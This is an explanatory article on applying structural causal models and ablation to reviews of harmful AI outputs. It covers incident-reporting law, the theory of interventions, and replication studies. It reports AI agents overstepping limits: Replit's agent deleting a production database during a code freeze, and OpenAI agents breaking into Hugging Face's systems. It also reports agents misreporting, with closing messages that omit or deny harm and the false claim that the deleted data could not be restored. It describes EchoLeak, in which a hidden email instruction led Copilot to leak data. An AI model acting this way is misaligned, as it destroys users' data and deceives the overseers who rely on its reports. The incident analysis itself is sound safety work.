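# Structural causal models and ablation in reviews of harmful neural network outputs

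## The question a review asks and the causal model behind it

A post-incident review of an AI system is an investigation that a developer, a regulator or an outside expert conducts after the system has caused harm. A neural network computes its output through billions of small numerical steps that nobody wrote by hand, and the reviewer may want to know which of them produced the harmful output. A structural causal model (SCM) describes mathematically what depends on what, precisely enough to give a definite meaning to the claim that some part of the network caused an output. Reviewers usually test such a claim by ablation. They replace the activity of one part with zero, an average or another uninformative value, rerun the network on the same input and compare the two outputs.

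Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together and adds that a doctor has approved the combination. The chatbot wrongly answers "Yes", and the user takes both and falls ill. A review of this case has to identify a cause, propose a remedy and estimate how likely the same harm is to recur, but the answer to one of these may not determine the others. The remark about the doctor may have changed the chatbot's answer from "No" to "Yes" in this conversation, while the easiest remedy is a filter on all questions about drug interactions, whether or not they mention a doctor's approval. How often the harm will recur depends on how many users write something similar, which cannot be determined by studying one conversation.

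### What the law asks for

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, according to the Commission's draft guidance (2025). The office has had the power to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice accept more detailed terms. They must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolution, and they must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). For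 high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That article has applied since August 2026, but amendments that the European Union adopted in July postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so until then it probably binds few providers, if any. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (National Law Review). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the contents of a Californian report as the incident's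 nature, its date and any association with the use of a frontier model, which do not include a cause.

It is not yet clear how much information these duties will produce. The European law is somewhat unclear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies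 had changed in response.

Article 73 comes closest of these texts to describing a review. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. Ablating a copy of the network would seem to be safe under that rule, but retraining the only copy plainly would not. The causal question in the article is coarse, because the duty to report depends on a causal link between the incident and "the AI system" as a whole. That may be enough for a regulator to act, but an engineer who has to repair the system needs more, because a finding that the model caused the harm doesn't show what to change in it.

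### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the theory of SCMs its present form. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, restate his definition, in which an SCM has four parts:

- a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model's equations determine;
- one equation for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from any exogenous variables that bear on it;
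- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

In a structural causal model, the equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left. If "street wet = rain" is one of the equations, changing the rain changes whether the street is wet, but wetting the street with a hose doesn't change the rain.

Most of the theory assumes that there are no cycles, meaning that no variable causes itself through a chain of others. Each setting of the exogenous variables then determines a unique value for every endogenous variable. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without this assumption. The equations may have no solution or several, and an intervention can leave a model without the unique solution it had before. For example, if two on-off switches A and B copy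 each other, both can be on or both can be off. If A copies B but B does the opposite of A, no setting satisfies the equations.

A second assumption concerns the exogenous variables, which are the model's outside inputs. Bongers and colleagues define them as independent, so knowing the value of one gives no information about another. Park and Lee allow them to depend on one another, but draw a double-headed arrow between the endogenous variables that such a dependence connects. The arrow means that those two variables may rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Neither assumption holds automatically for a learned system, least of all for one that takes its own earlier outputs as input.

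An intervention, written do(V = v), replaces the equation for V with the constant v and leaves every other equation alone. One then solves the altered model as before. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a hard intervention, as distinct from a soft one, which replaces the equation with a different function. Because the other equations are unchanged, variables downstream of V respond to the new value by their usual rules. Variables upstream are unaffected, since the link from V's causes to V has been cut.

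### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Setting V to v differs from looking at the cases where V happened to equal v, and Park and Lee give an example in which the two lead to opposite conclusions. A clinic offers two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1. A number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, stands for the patient's age. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ηX, so treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by η. If η = 0.2, the clinic's records show that 25% of patients on treatment 1 recovered and that nobody on treatment 0 did, because everybody on treatment 0 was old. But if all patients got the same treatment, 20% would recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0.

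A reviewer may search a chatbot's logs and find that some part of the network was active in nearly every harmful conversation. That part may have produced the harm, or it may have responded to a feature of the prompts that produced the harm through other parts of the network.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from a lower level does not in general answer a question at a higher one. For the medicines case, with "the part" standing for whatever piece of the network is under suspicion, they look like this:

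| Level | Form | Question about the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | Among logged conversations, how much more common are harmful answers when the part is active? |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | If the developer switched the part off for all users, how often would harmful answers occur? |
| Counterfactual | P(y under do(x), given what in fact happened) | In this conversation, would the answer have been "No" if the part had been off? |

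A review has to answer questions at all three levels. A finding of cause is a counterfactual claim because it concerns one conversation that has already happened. Choosing a remedy is a question at the second level, intervention, because the developer wants to know what a change would do across many prompts, most of which nobody has typed yet. Counting cases in the logs may be enough to estimate the rate of recurrence as long as nothing changes, but once the developer has altered the network, the rate also becomes a question about an intervention.

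In medicine, the counterfactual level is the hardest to reach. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so has to argue from other patients about whether a drug cured this one. In an SCM, a counterfactual keeps the exogenous variables at the values they had in the actual case, applies the intervention and solves the equations again. A reviewer can do this with a neural network if someone kept those values, but often nobody has. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants records from before an incident because the relevant information tends to be scattered, and some of it may have been overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident.

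### A transformer as a causal model

Most current language models are transformers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The network keeps a running total for each position in the text, called the residual stream. This total starts as the token's vector, and every later part of the network adds to it.

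The network consists of layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads and one MLP layer. An attention head works out, for a given position, how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the stream. Attention is how information gets from one word to another. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of units called neurons) handles each position separately. If r is the residual stream as it enters a layer, h₁ to hₖ are the layer's heads and g is its MLP, then, apart from some rescaling, the layer computes

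r′ = r + h₁(r) + … + hₖ(r)

r″ = r′ + g(r′)

and passes r″ on to the next layer. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one unnormalised score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e to the power z. Sampling then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, the system appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token.

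Reducing the logits to one number is useful for a review. The harm margin m is the logit of the harmful continuation minus the logit of the safe one. In the medicines case, it is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". When m is positive, the network gives the harmful answer a higher probability than the safe one.

A neural network translates almost directly into an SCM. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows this for a small network with two hidden layers: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). These three functions are the SCM's equations. The input X is exogenous, while the hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous. An activation is the set of numbers that some part of the network produces on a given input. The distribution over X represents the population of inputs the investigator cares about. Setting one neuron in H₂ to zero is a hard intervention,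 and so is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. The network has no internal randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same result.

A transformer can be described with the same kind of causal model, using many more variables. The prompt is exogenous. If the reviewer counts the sampled token as the outcome, the random draw that picks it is exogenous too. The endogenous variables are the output of each head at each position, the output of each MLP layer, the residual stream between layers, and the logits. Within one pass through the network, every activation depends only on earlier ones, so the causal model has no cycles. Geiger and colleagues instead treat the prompt as an ordinary variable with a constant equation, which the experimenter overwrites to feed in an input. This gives the same results.

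The weights, which are the numbers set by training, are constants in this model's equations. An SCM of the trained network can therefore help reviewers find which part of the network produced the "Yes". Explaining why training left the network with such a part would require a model of the training process.

Scientists who use SCMs in other fields seldom have this much access to the system they study. An epidemiologist has to guess at the equations from data and argue about which arrows exist, whereas a network's developer has every equation and can set any variable to any value. Geiger and colleagues draw this contrast with brains, economies and the weather, but they also acknowledge that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that knowing them does not amount to understanding it. A complete list of activations and weights would fully explain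 the "Yes", but no regulator, doctor or engineer could use it. Components are parts of the network on which one can intervene, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations. A reviewer has to pick a few of them and say something true about what they did.

### Two heads and one harmful answer

A model with one input and two components is enough to show how quickly that becomes difficult. Let x be 1 if the prompt mentions a doctor's approval and 0 if it does not. Head A becomes active whenever the mention is there. Head B is a backup, active only when the mention is there and A is off. Either head, when active, pushes the answer towards "Yes":

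A = x

B = x(1 − A)

m = 3A + 3B − 2

When neither head is active, the margin is −2, which favours the safe answer. Each head adds 3, so either one alone is enough to make the margin positive. The sum is a fair simplification of a transformer, where every component adds its output to the same residual stream. In this example, the network always gives the answer with the higher logit, so chance plays no part. If it sampled its answer instead, a margin of 1 would make "Yes" about 2.7 times as likely as "No".

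In the incident, x was 1. The reviewer first computes the actual run. The reviewer then ablates head A by setting it to zero and solves the remaining equations again with the same prompt.

| | x | A | B | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 | harmful |
| do(A = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | harmful |

The margin has not changed. With A removed, the equation for B gives 1 instead of 0, and B adds the same 3 points that A had added.

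Suppose 100 out of 10,000 prompts mention a doctor's approval. In those 100 conversations, A is active and the answer is harmful. In the other 9,900, A is off and the answer is right, so the association between A and harmful answers is perfect. Switching A off in every conversation still leaves 100 harmful answers, although the logs would have led the reviewer to expect fewer.

Under the "but for" test, long used in law, an event caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The harmful answer would have come without head A, so by this test A was not a cause. Neither was B, which was off the whole time. This result is sound as advice on a remedy, since removing only head A would have fixed nothing. But it is hard to accept as an explanation of why this user got a "Yes", because B contributed nothing to that answer and A supplied all 3 points that lifted the margin above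 zero.

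## Reproduce the incident and test causes outside the network

The reviewer in the two-head example had the exact prompt, the network's equations and a fixed rule for picking the answer. Real reviews seldom begin with all of these, and the network may not be the first place to look. A deployed model runs inside ordinary software. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are placed before the user's text. Other code, called scaffolding, assembles the text for the network, passes the network's requests to tools such as a browser or a database, and returns the results. A mistake in any of these can lead to harm even when the network responds to its input as it normally would.

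So far the prompt has been exogenous. To test causes outside the network, the reviewer needs a larger causal model in which the prompt is endogenous and depends on the user, the scaffolding and the tools. If an upstream bug put the wrong text into the prompt, ablating heads would mostly identify the heads that respond to that text, and switching them off would be a poor repair. Outside causes are also easier to test, because anyone who can run the system can delete a line of instructions and try again without access to activations.

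Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in spring 2026, users complained that the company's models had got worse at programming. The company found three causes, none of them in the weights. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A caching bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once, after a long pause. And a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Staff confirmed the harm from that line by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the line lowered performance by 3%. They called these removals ablations, although they removed text rather than a component's activity. The caching bug took more than a week to find, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions.

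An incident can have several kinds of cause at once. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort them into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information that reaches the agent) and cognitive errors (visible mistakes in how the agent handled its input). An agent here is a model that acts through tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant give away private data. The scaffolding did not filter the email, an attacker had written it, and the model complied. Nobody can tell from public information whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

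### Records needed for a rerun

To run the case again, a reviewer needs the following from the time of the incident:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it;
- the full context, meaning all the text that went into the network, including the system prompt, earlier turns and retrieved documents;
- snapshots of the files, databases and accounts that the agent could read or change;
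- the results that each tool returned, with any errors;
- the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, a number that controls how often unlikely tokens come up, and the random seed, without which nobody can attempt a rerun with the same random draw.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the version, temperature and seed, and that developers keep the more sensitive logs and give them to investigators on request. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If harm comes to light after six weeks, a reviewer may therefore have a complaint but lack the context needed to rerun the incident.

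Even good records don't guarantee that the failure will recur. Chawla and Koul (2026) give three reasons in *Chronicle*: the network's arithmetic can differ slightly from run to run, tools read data that has since changed, and an agent rarely repeats a long sequence of steps exactly. Their software records whatever crosses each point where a run can vary, such as a call to the model or a tool. A developer can then replay some of these crossings from the record and run the rest live with new code. In tests on six recorded failures, these partial replays always failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code. Recording added 23 microseconds per crossing, which is negligible next to the time a model call takes. However, the model's responses were simulated, so the experiment tested the code around the model and not what the model would decide if it faced the situation again.

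### Turning a report into an experiment

To test a suspected cause, someone has to have a model make the decision again several times, with and without that cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ROGUE-AI that does this from public reports, without the company's logs. It first rewrites a report as a causal claim with five parts. In one example, from July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build apps by chatting, deleted a live database although the user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change.

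| Part | Meaning | Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| T | task | fix a broken search in a demo app |
| E | environment | a code repository under a freeze |
| H | hazard, the part of E that the report blames | tests that use the production database |
| a* | the agent's action | run the tests |
| h | harm | production records lost |

If the report is right, the harm should be more common in an environment that contains the hazard than in one that lacks it. The size of the effect for a model M is

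τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

The formula uses do because the experimenter sets the hazard. AI agents build two offline copies of the environment, one with the hazard and one without. The copy without the hazard is a matched control, which removes only the blamed cause and keeps the task and whatever made the action attractive. In the Replit control, the tests write to a temporary database. If the blamed cause is malicious text, the control replaces it with neutral text of the same length. Models then attempt the task in both copies, and ordinary code checks the files, records and sent messages for harm. The agent's own account isn't used as evidence because it can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 harmful sessions of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the closing message omitted or denied the harm.

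Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication:

- The hazard is reachable. A scripted reckless agent causes the harm when the hazard is there.
- The harm needs the hazard. The same reckless agent causes no harm in the control.
- The two copies differ only in the hazard, which code checks by comparing files, tools and prompts.
- An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes.
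- Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps.

If the first three hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt case. Whether the rebuilt case resembles the reported one depends on the other two.

Requiring that the harm depend on the hazard pushes the control's harm rate towards zero by design. For example, tests that write to a temporary database can hardly wipe the production one, whatever the agent does. A low harm rate in the controls is therefore mostly a check that the build works. The model's harm rate with the hazard present is more informative, because it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

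Wang and colleagues use Fisher's exact test to decide whether a difference could be luck. Given the total number of harmful sessions, the test calculates how often chance alone would put at least this many of them in the incident condition. Suppose one model runs three times in each condition, with harm in all three incident sessions and in no control. Chance would produce that split once in 20 times, a p-value of exactly 0.05. The threshold is a p-value below 0.05, so three runs of one model in each condition can never meet it. Pooling five models gives 15 sessions in each condition, and five harmful incident sessions against no harmful controls then give a p-value of about 0.02. With around a hundred claims to test, some would pass by luck, so the p-values are raised using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. A replication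 is "supported" if it passes after the correction and "suggestive" if it shows some harm but doesn't pass.

### How often the harm came back

The system produced 108 replications of 96 incidents from 253 collected reports. Two models from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted them, normally three times per condition. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of incident sessions ended in harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. On the 63 replications where it could be scored, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its incident sessions, while the other five models ranged from 15% to 35%.

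Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, counting a replication as reproduced if at least one incident session ended in harm. The five models reproduced 57 of the 108 (53%) in the main runs. Of those 57, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive and two had no finished control. When the researchers retried the other 51, older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them unchanged. Another 16 were reproduced in later rounds, for example after the agent got more turns or the builders added a product detail that the report had left out. The control received every such change too. The 89% figure is good evidence that most of these reported harms can happen, but the 32 supported replications in the main runs are a better measure of how often a statistical test supported the blamed cause.

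Twelve replications never produced the harm, but this doesn't show that those reports were false. Seven of them involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports gave the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it, so the builders had to guess the rest. There is some evidence of how much such guesses matter. A second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, and the two versions gave the same result, whether the incident repeated or not, for only six.

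Sometimes an outsider can test only the first part of an incident. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents first coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and some later attacked Hugging Face's systems. The attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline copy cannot include. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt just the coordination, with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is decent evidence that the listing caused the posting in this model, but it doesn't show what caused the attack.

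### The Replit deletion

The Replit case has more public detail than most. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the agent reportedly deleted a live database during the freeze and then wrongly said that nobody could restore it. The user was Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. SaaStr says the biggest issue was that development work and live data shared a database.

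The rebuild asks an agent to repair a broken search. A README file mentions that preview, test and production share one database. The test setup recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the claim that a routine step can delete production data when environments share a database.

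The rebuilt case is weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, his screenshots show the agent's statement that it had run a command called "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked" on finding the database apparently empty. The panic is a claim about motive, which would need separate investigation. The rebuilt case contains no empty database and no such command, and its agent reaches the same hazard through the tests instead. Lemkin was also using Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which was among the five models, and The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit presumably had better records. Reviewers with access to them could rerun the original model from the step before the deletion, which no outsider can do.

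The results also vary by model, which the average obscures. The hazard was present every time, but GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in six main sessions and 60 repeats. Two other models, running inside the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code, asked for permission because of the freeze and caused no harm in three sessions each.

A very small causal model is enough to see what follows. Let H be 1 if the database is shared, R be 1 if the agent runs a destructive step during the freeze, and h be 1 if production data is lost:

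h = H × R

In the incident both H and R were 1. Setting either to 0 makes h equal to 0, so both pass the "but for" test, unlike the two heads in the earlier example. The matched control sets H to 0 and confirms that the shared database was a cause in the rebuild. It cannot rule out the network as a cause, because R depends on both the network and the text it was given. Swapping one model for another while keeping everything else the same is a crude intervention on the whole network, and in this case it changed the outcome. This may not matter much for the remedy, because Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and production, which protects the data whichever model is running. But an agent that ignores a freeze can still do damage elsewhere, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's fixes would enforce a freeze.

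A small difference between models does not rule out a cause inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. They conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. That is fair as a prediction for these five models, but a flaw that all five networks share would add nothing to the 2% and could still be a cause in every session.

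### Ablating lines of Grok's instructions

The best-known incident in which a developer reported ablations is probably that of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the evening of 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company said staff then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the wording and concluded that three lines were responsible. These were instructions to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

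An ablation of this kind is a real intervention. If the network, the posts and the sampling settings stay the same and the hateful replies stop when a line is removed, that line was a cause of those replies. The statement omits how many posts the staff tried and how often the replies were hateful with and without each line, which a reader would need to judge the strength of the evidence. It also doesn't describe tests of combinations. If any one of the three lines was enough to cause the replies, removing them one at a time would have changed nothing, just as ablating head A changed nothing while head B remained as a backup. Three lines allow only eight combinations, so the staff could have tested them all with little effort. Combinations have mattered in practice, since Anthropic found that its line about brevity did its damage together with other changes to the prompt.

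The experiment could show only one thing about the network, which is that these instructions were enough to produce such posts with these weights. Because every run used the same weights, the experiment could not show which components turned the instructions into hate speech, or whether another network would have responded to the same instructions with mere rudeness.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. Musk seemed less sure. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. Before xAI had explained itself, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full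 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. He was discussing a different line of the prompt, which xAI had publicly deleted, so the company's later account doesn't quite refute him. The two explanations are compatible, because instructions to be blunt and to echo the user can bring out only what training has made available. To separate the contributions, a reviewer could run the same instructions on an earlier version of Grok or intervene inside the network. Outsiders could do neither with what xAI had published, and The Decoder notes that the company had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

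Grok later produced the same word for a different reason. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The search result was a cause in this case, and a reviewer who had saved the prompt but not the tool results would have missed it.

### Edits at the harmful step

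Whole-session reruns show that a hazard matters on average, but a review of one incident has to establish what mattered in that session. Wang and colleagues came closer to this with a finer test on 208 harmful sessions. They returned to the point in each session just before the agent first did something harmful, and had the same model choose five more times from exactly the same text. Then they made one edit at a time and had the model choose five more times after each. An edit could remove the task's request for the step, add a warning about the hazard, repeat a rule in the user's message, or delete text that a third party had written. As a control, they added a neutral note of equal length to check whether any added text would change the choice.

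An edit counted as a cause only if it at least halved the harm rate and the 95% confidence intervals for the rates with and without the edit did not overlap. With five choices on each side, only a fall from five harmful choices to none meets this standard. A fall from five to one fails because five out of five is compatible with an underlying rate as low as 57%, and one out of five with a rate as high as 62%. At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions. Because the standard is so strict, this count probably understates how often something outside the network made the difference. In 94 of the 118, the task instructions had called for the harmful step or the agent had lacked information about the hazard. In 62 sessions more than one edit passed, so it would be misleading to name a single cause of the harm.

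In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit prevented it, not even a warning in the last tool output before the choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15, while GPT-5.6-luna had none. An untried edit might have worked, and separating the databases or withholding the credentials would have prevented much of the damage regardless. These sessions are still the strongest candidates for examining the network's components, because the network had the relevant fact in its input and acted as if it did not. An outside reviewer could attempt this with DeepSeek's model, whose weights are public, but would need Google's help to do it with Gemini.

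## Draw the causal graph and look for feedback

To examine the network's part in such a session, a reviewer first has to set out which variables could have affected which. A causal graph does this with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most SCM theory applies only to graphs without cycles. Feedback in learned systems can seem to create cycles, as when a chatbot reads its own earlier words or an agent reads files it has changed, but whether it does depends on what the reviewer counts as one variable.

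### One pass through the network

Every activation in a transformer belongs to a layer and to a position in the text. A head in layer 5 at position 20 reads only what the token vectors and layers 1 to 4 have added to the residual stream at positions 1 to 20. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes the restriction on positions, which engineers call causal masking. Within layer 5, the MLP runs after the heads. Every arrow in the causal graph therefore leads from an earlier computation to a later one, so no path of arrows can return to its starting point.

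The order of the layers alone rules out cycles in one pass. When the network writes more than one token, masking matters because it prevents a new token from affecting activations at earlier positions. Those activations keep their values for the rest of the answer, so the reviewer needs only one variable for each. But if the scaffolding edits the earlier text, as Anthropic's caching bug did when it deleted the model's reasoning, the network recomputes everything after the edit from different text, and the new activations need their own variables.

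### Giving every step its own variables

Loosely speaking, the text that a chatbot writes depends on the text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid this circularity by giving each token a separate set of variables. If S₀ is the prompt, then for token i

Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Here D is the network's list of probabilities for the next token, T is the output token, S is the text so far, and U is the exogenous random draw. In the unrolled graph, each step has its own copy of these variables, so S₅ depends on S₄ and not on itself. Intervening on S₅ leaves S₀ to S₄ unchanged, and the equations then recompute every later token.

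*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) unrolls an agent's session in the same way. Each step has a state (all the text the agent bases its decision on), an action and a tool result, which becomes part of the next state. Shah used simulated tools and did not cover real tools with side effects. For an incident such as the Replit deletion, the graph also needs a variable for the contents of the database after each step, because a command at step 10 can change what the agent reads at step 30.

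Some chatbots also store notes between rounds of a conversation. A wrong answer can then affect the next round through the notes or through the user's next question. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates these two routes by replacing an answer with a correct or a wrong version that differ in a single claim. The program that updates the notes and the program that generates the next question can receive the same version or different ones, and the study compares sessions started from all four combinations. A causal graph of this process needs separate variables for each round, because a graph with one variable for all the answers and one for the notes would have a cycle.

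*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the general reason unrolling works. If every cause belongs to time t and every effect to time t + 1, the graph has no cycles, whatever the pattern of links.

### What unrolling costs

Unrolling turns one head into many variables. In an answer of 500 tokens, head A has a separate activation for each token, and ablating one of them is a different intervention from ablating them all. Suppose the chatbot's answer about the two medicines has three sentences. Let Aₜ be 1 if head A is active while the network writes sentence t, and let yₜ be 1 if that sentence says the combination is safe. The head is active throughout, and the network also repeats whatever it has already said:

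yₜ = 1 if Aₜ = 1 or yₜ₋₁ = 1, and otherwise yₜ = 0 (with y₀ = 0)

| Ablation of head A | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sentence 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sentence 2 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sentence 3 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who ablated the head one sentence at a time and looked at the final sentence would conclude that the head did not cause the harm, although the harm disappears when the head is off throughout. A developer choosing a remedy needs the result of ablating the head at all steps, because a repair to the weights changes the head at every step. Someone who wants to know when the answer went wrong needs the results for single steps. There are seven ways to ablate one head across three sentences, but about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ ways across 500 tokens, so nobody can try them all. A finding that "head A was ablated" is incomplete unless it lists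 the steps at which the head was off.

An early change can also alter the rest of the session. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats each step of an agent's session as dependent on all the steps before it, so replacing one step means rerunning all the later ones. If an ablation changes one word in the agent's plan, the agent may open a different file, and what follows may have little in common with the incident. Shah points out that this can make an irrelevant step look like a cause, because resampling an early step also resamples the decisive later one.

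Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works this out for a chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The steps are, in order, an irrelevant step, a retrieval, another irrelevant step and a tool call. The tool call copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call values. In the actual run, the first step was 0 and the others were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when one step is redrawn at random. The total effect is measured with later steps free to respond to the change, and the direct effect with those steps held at their original values.

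| Redrawn step | Total effect, new random draws later | Total effect, original random draws later | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random draws, the irrelevant opening step gets the same score as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain, so collecting more runs would not help. Reusing the original draws removes the error, but only if someone recorded them. Even then, a score of zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the retrieval, the retrieval's two routes to the outcome cancel and its total effect is zero.

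Keeping the later steps fixed, by contrast, means the direct effect describes a session that would rarely happen, because the agent would make the original tool call only one time in ten once the retrieval has changed. *EDGE* (2026) offers a compromise for groups of agents. It rewrites a faulty step, keeps all the recorded tool results and lets the later reasoning change. This stops the session from drifting too far, but an agent that now asks for a different file may still receive the old one.

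Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. Mahale compared this rule with blaming the step that has the largest total effect under the original draws. The two rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Under Shah's rule, the blame always fell on the tool call, where the outcome became settled. Under Mahale's, it usually fell on the retrieval, which supplied the value that the tool call acted on. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so a reviewer has to state which question the finding answers.

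### Where cycles do arise

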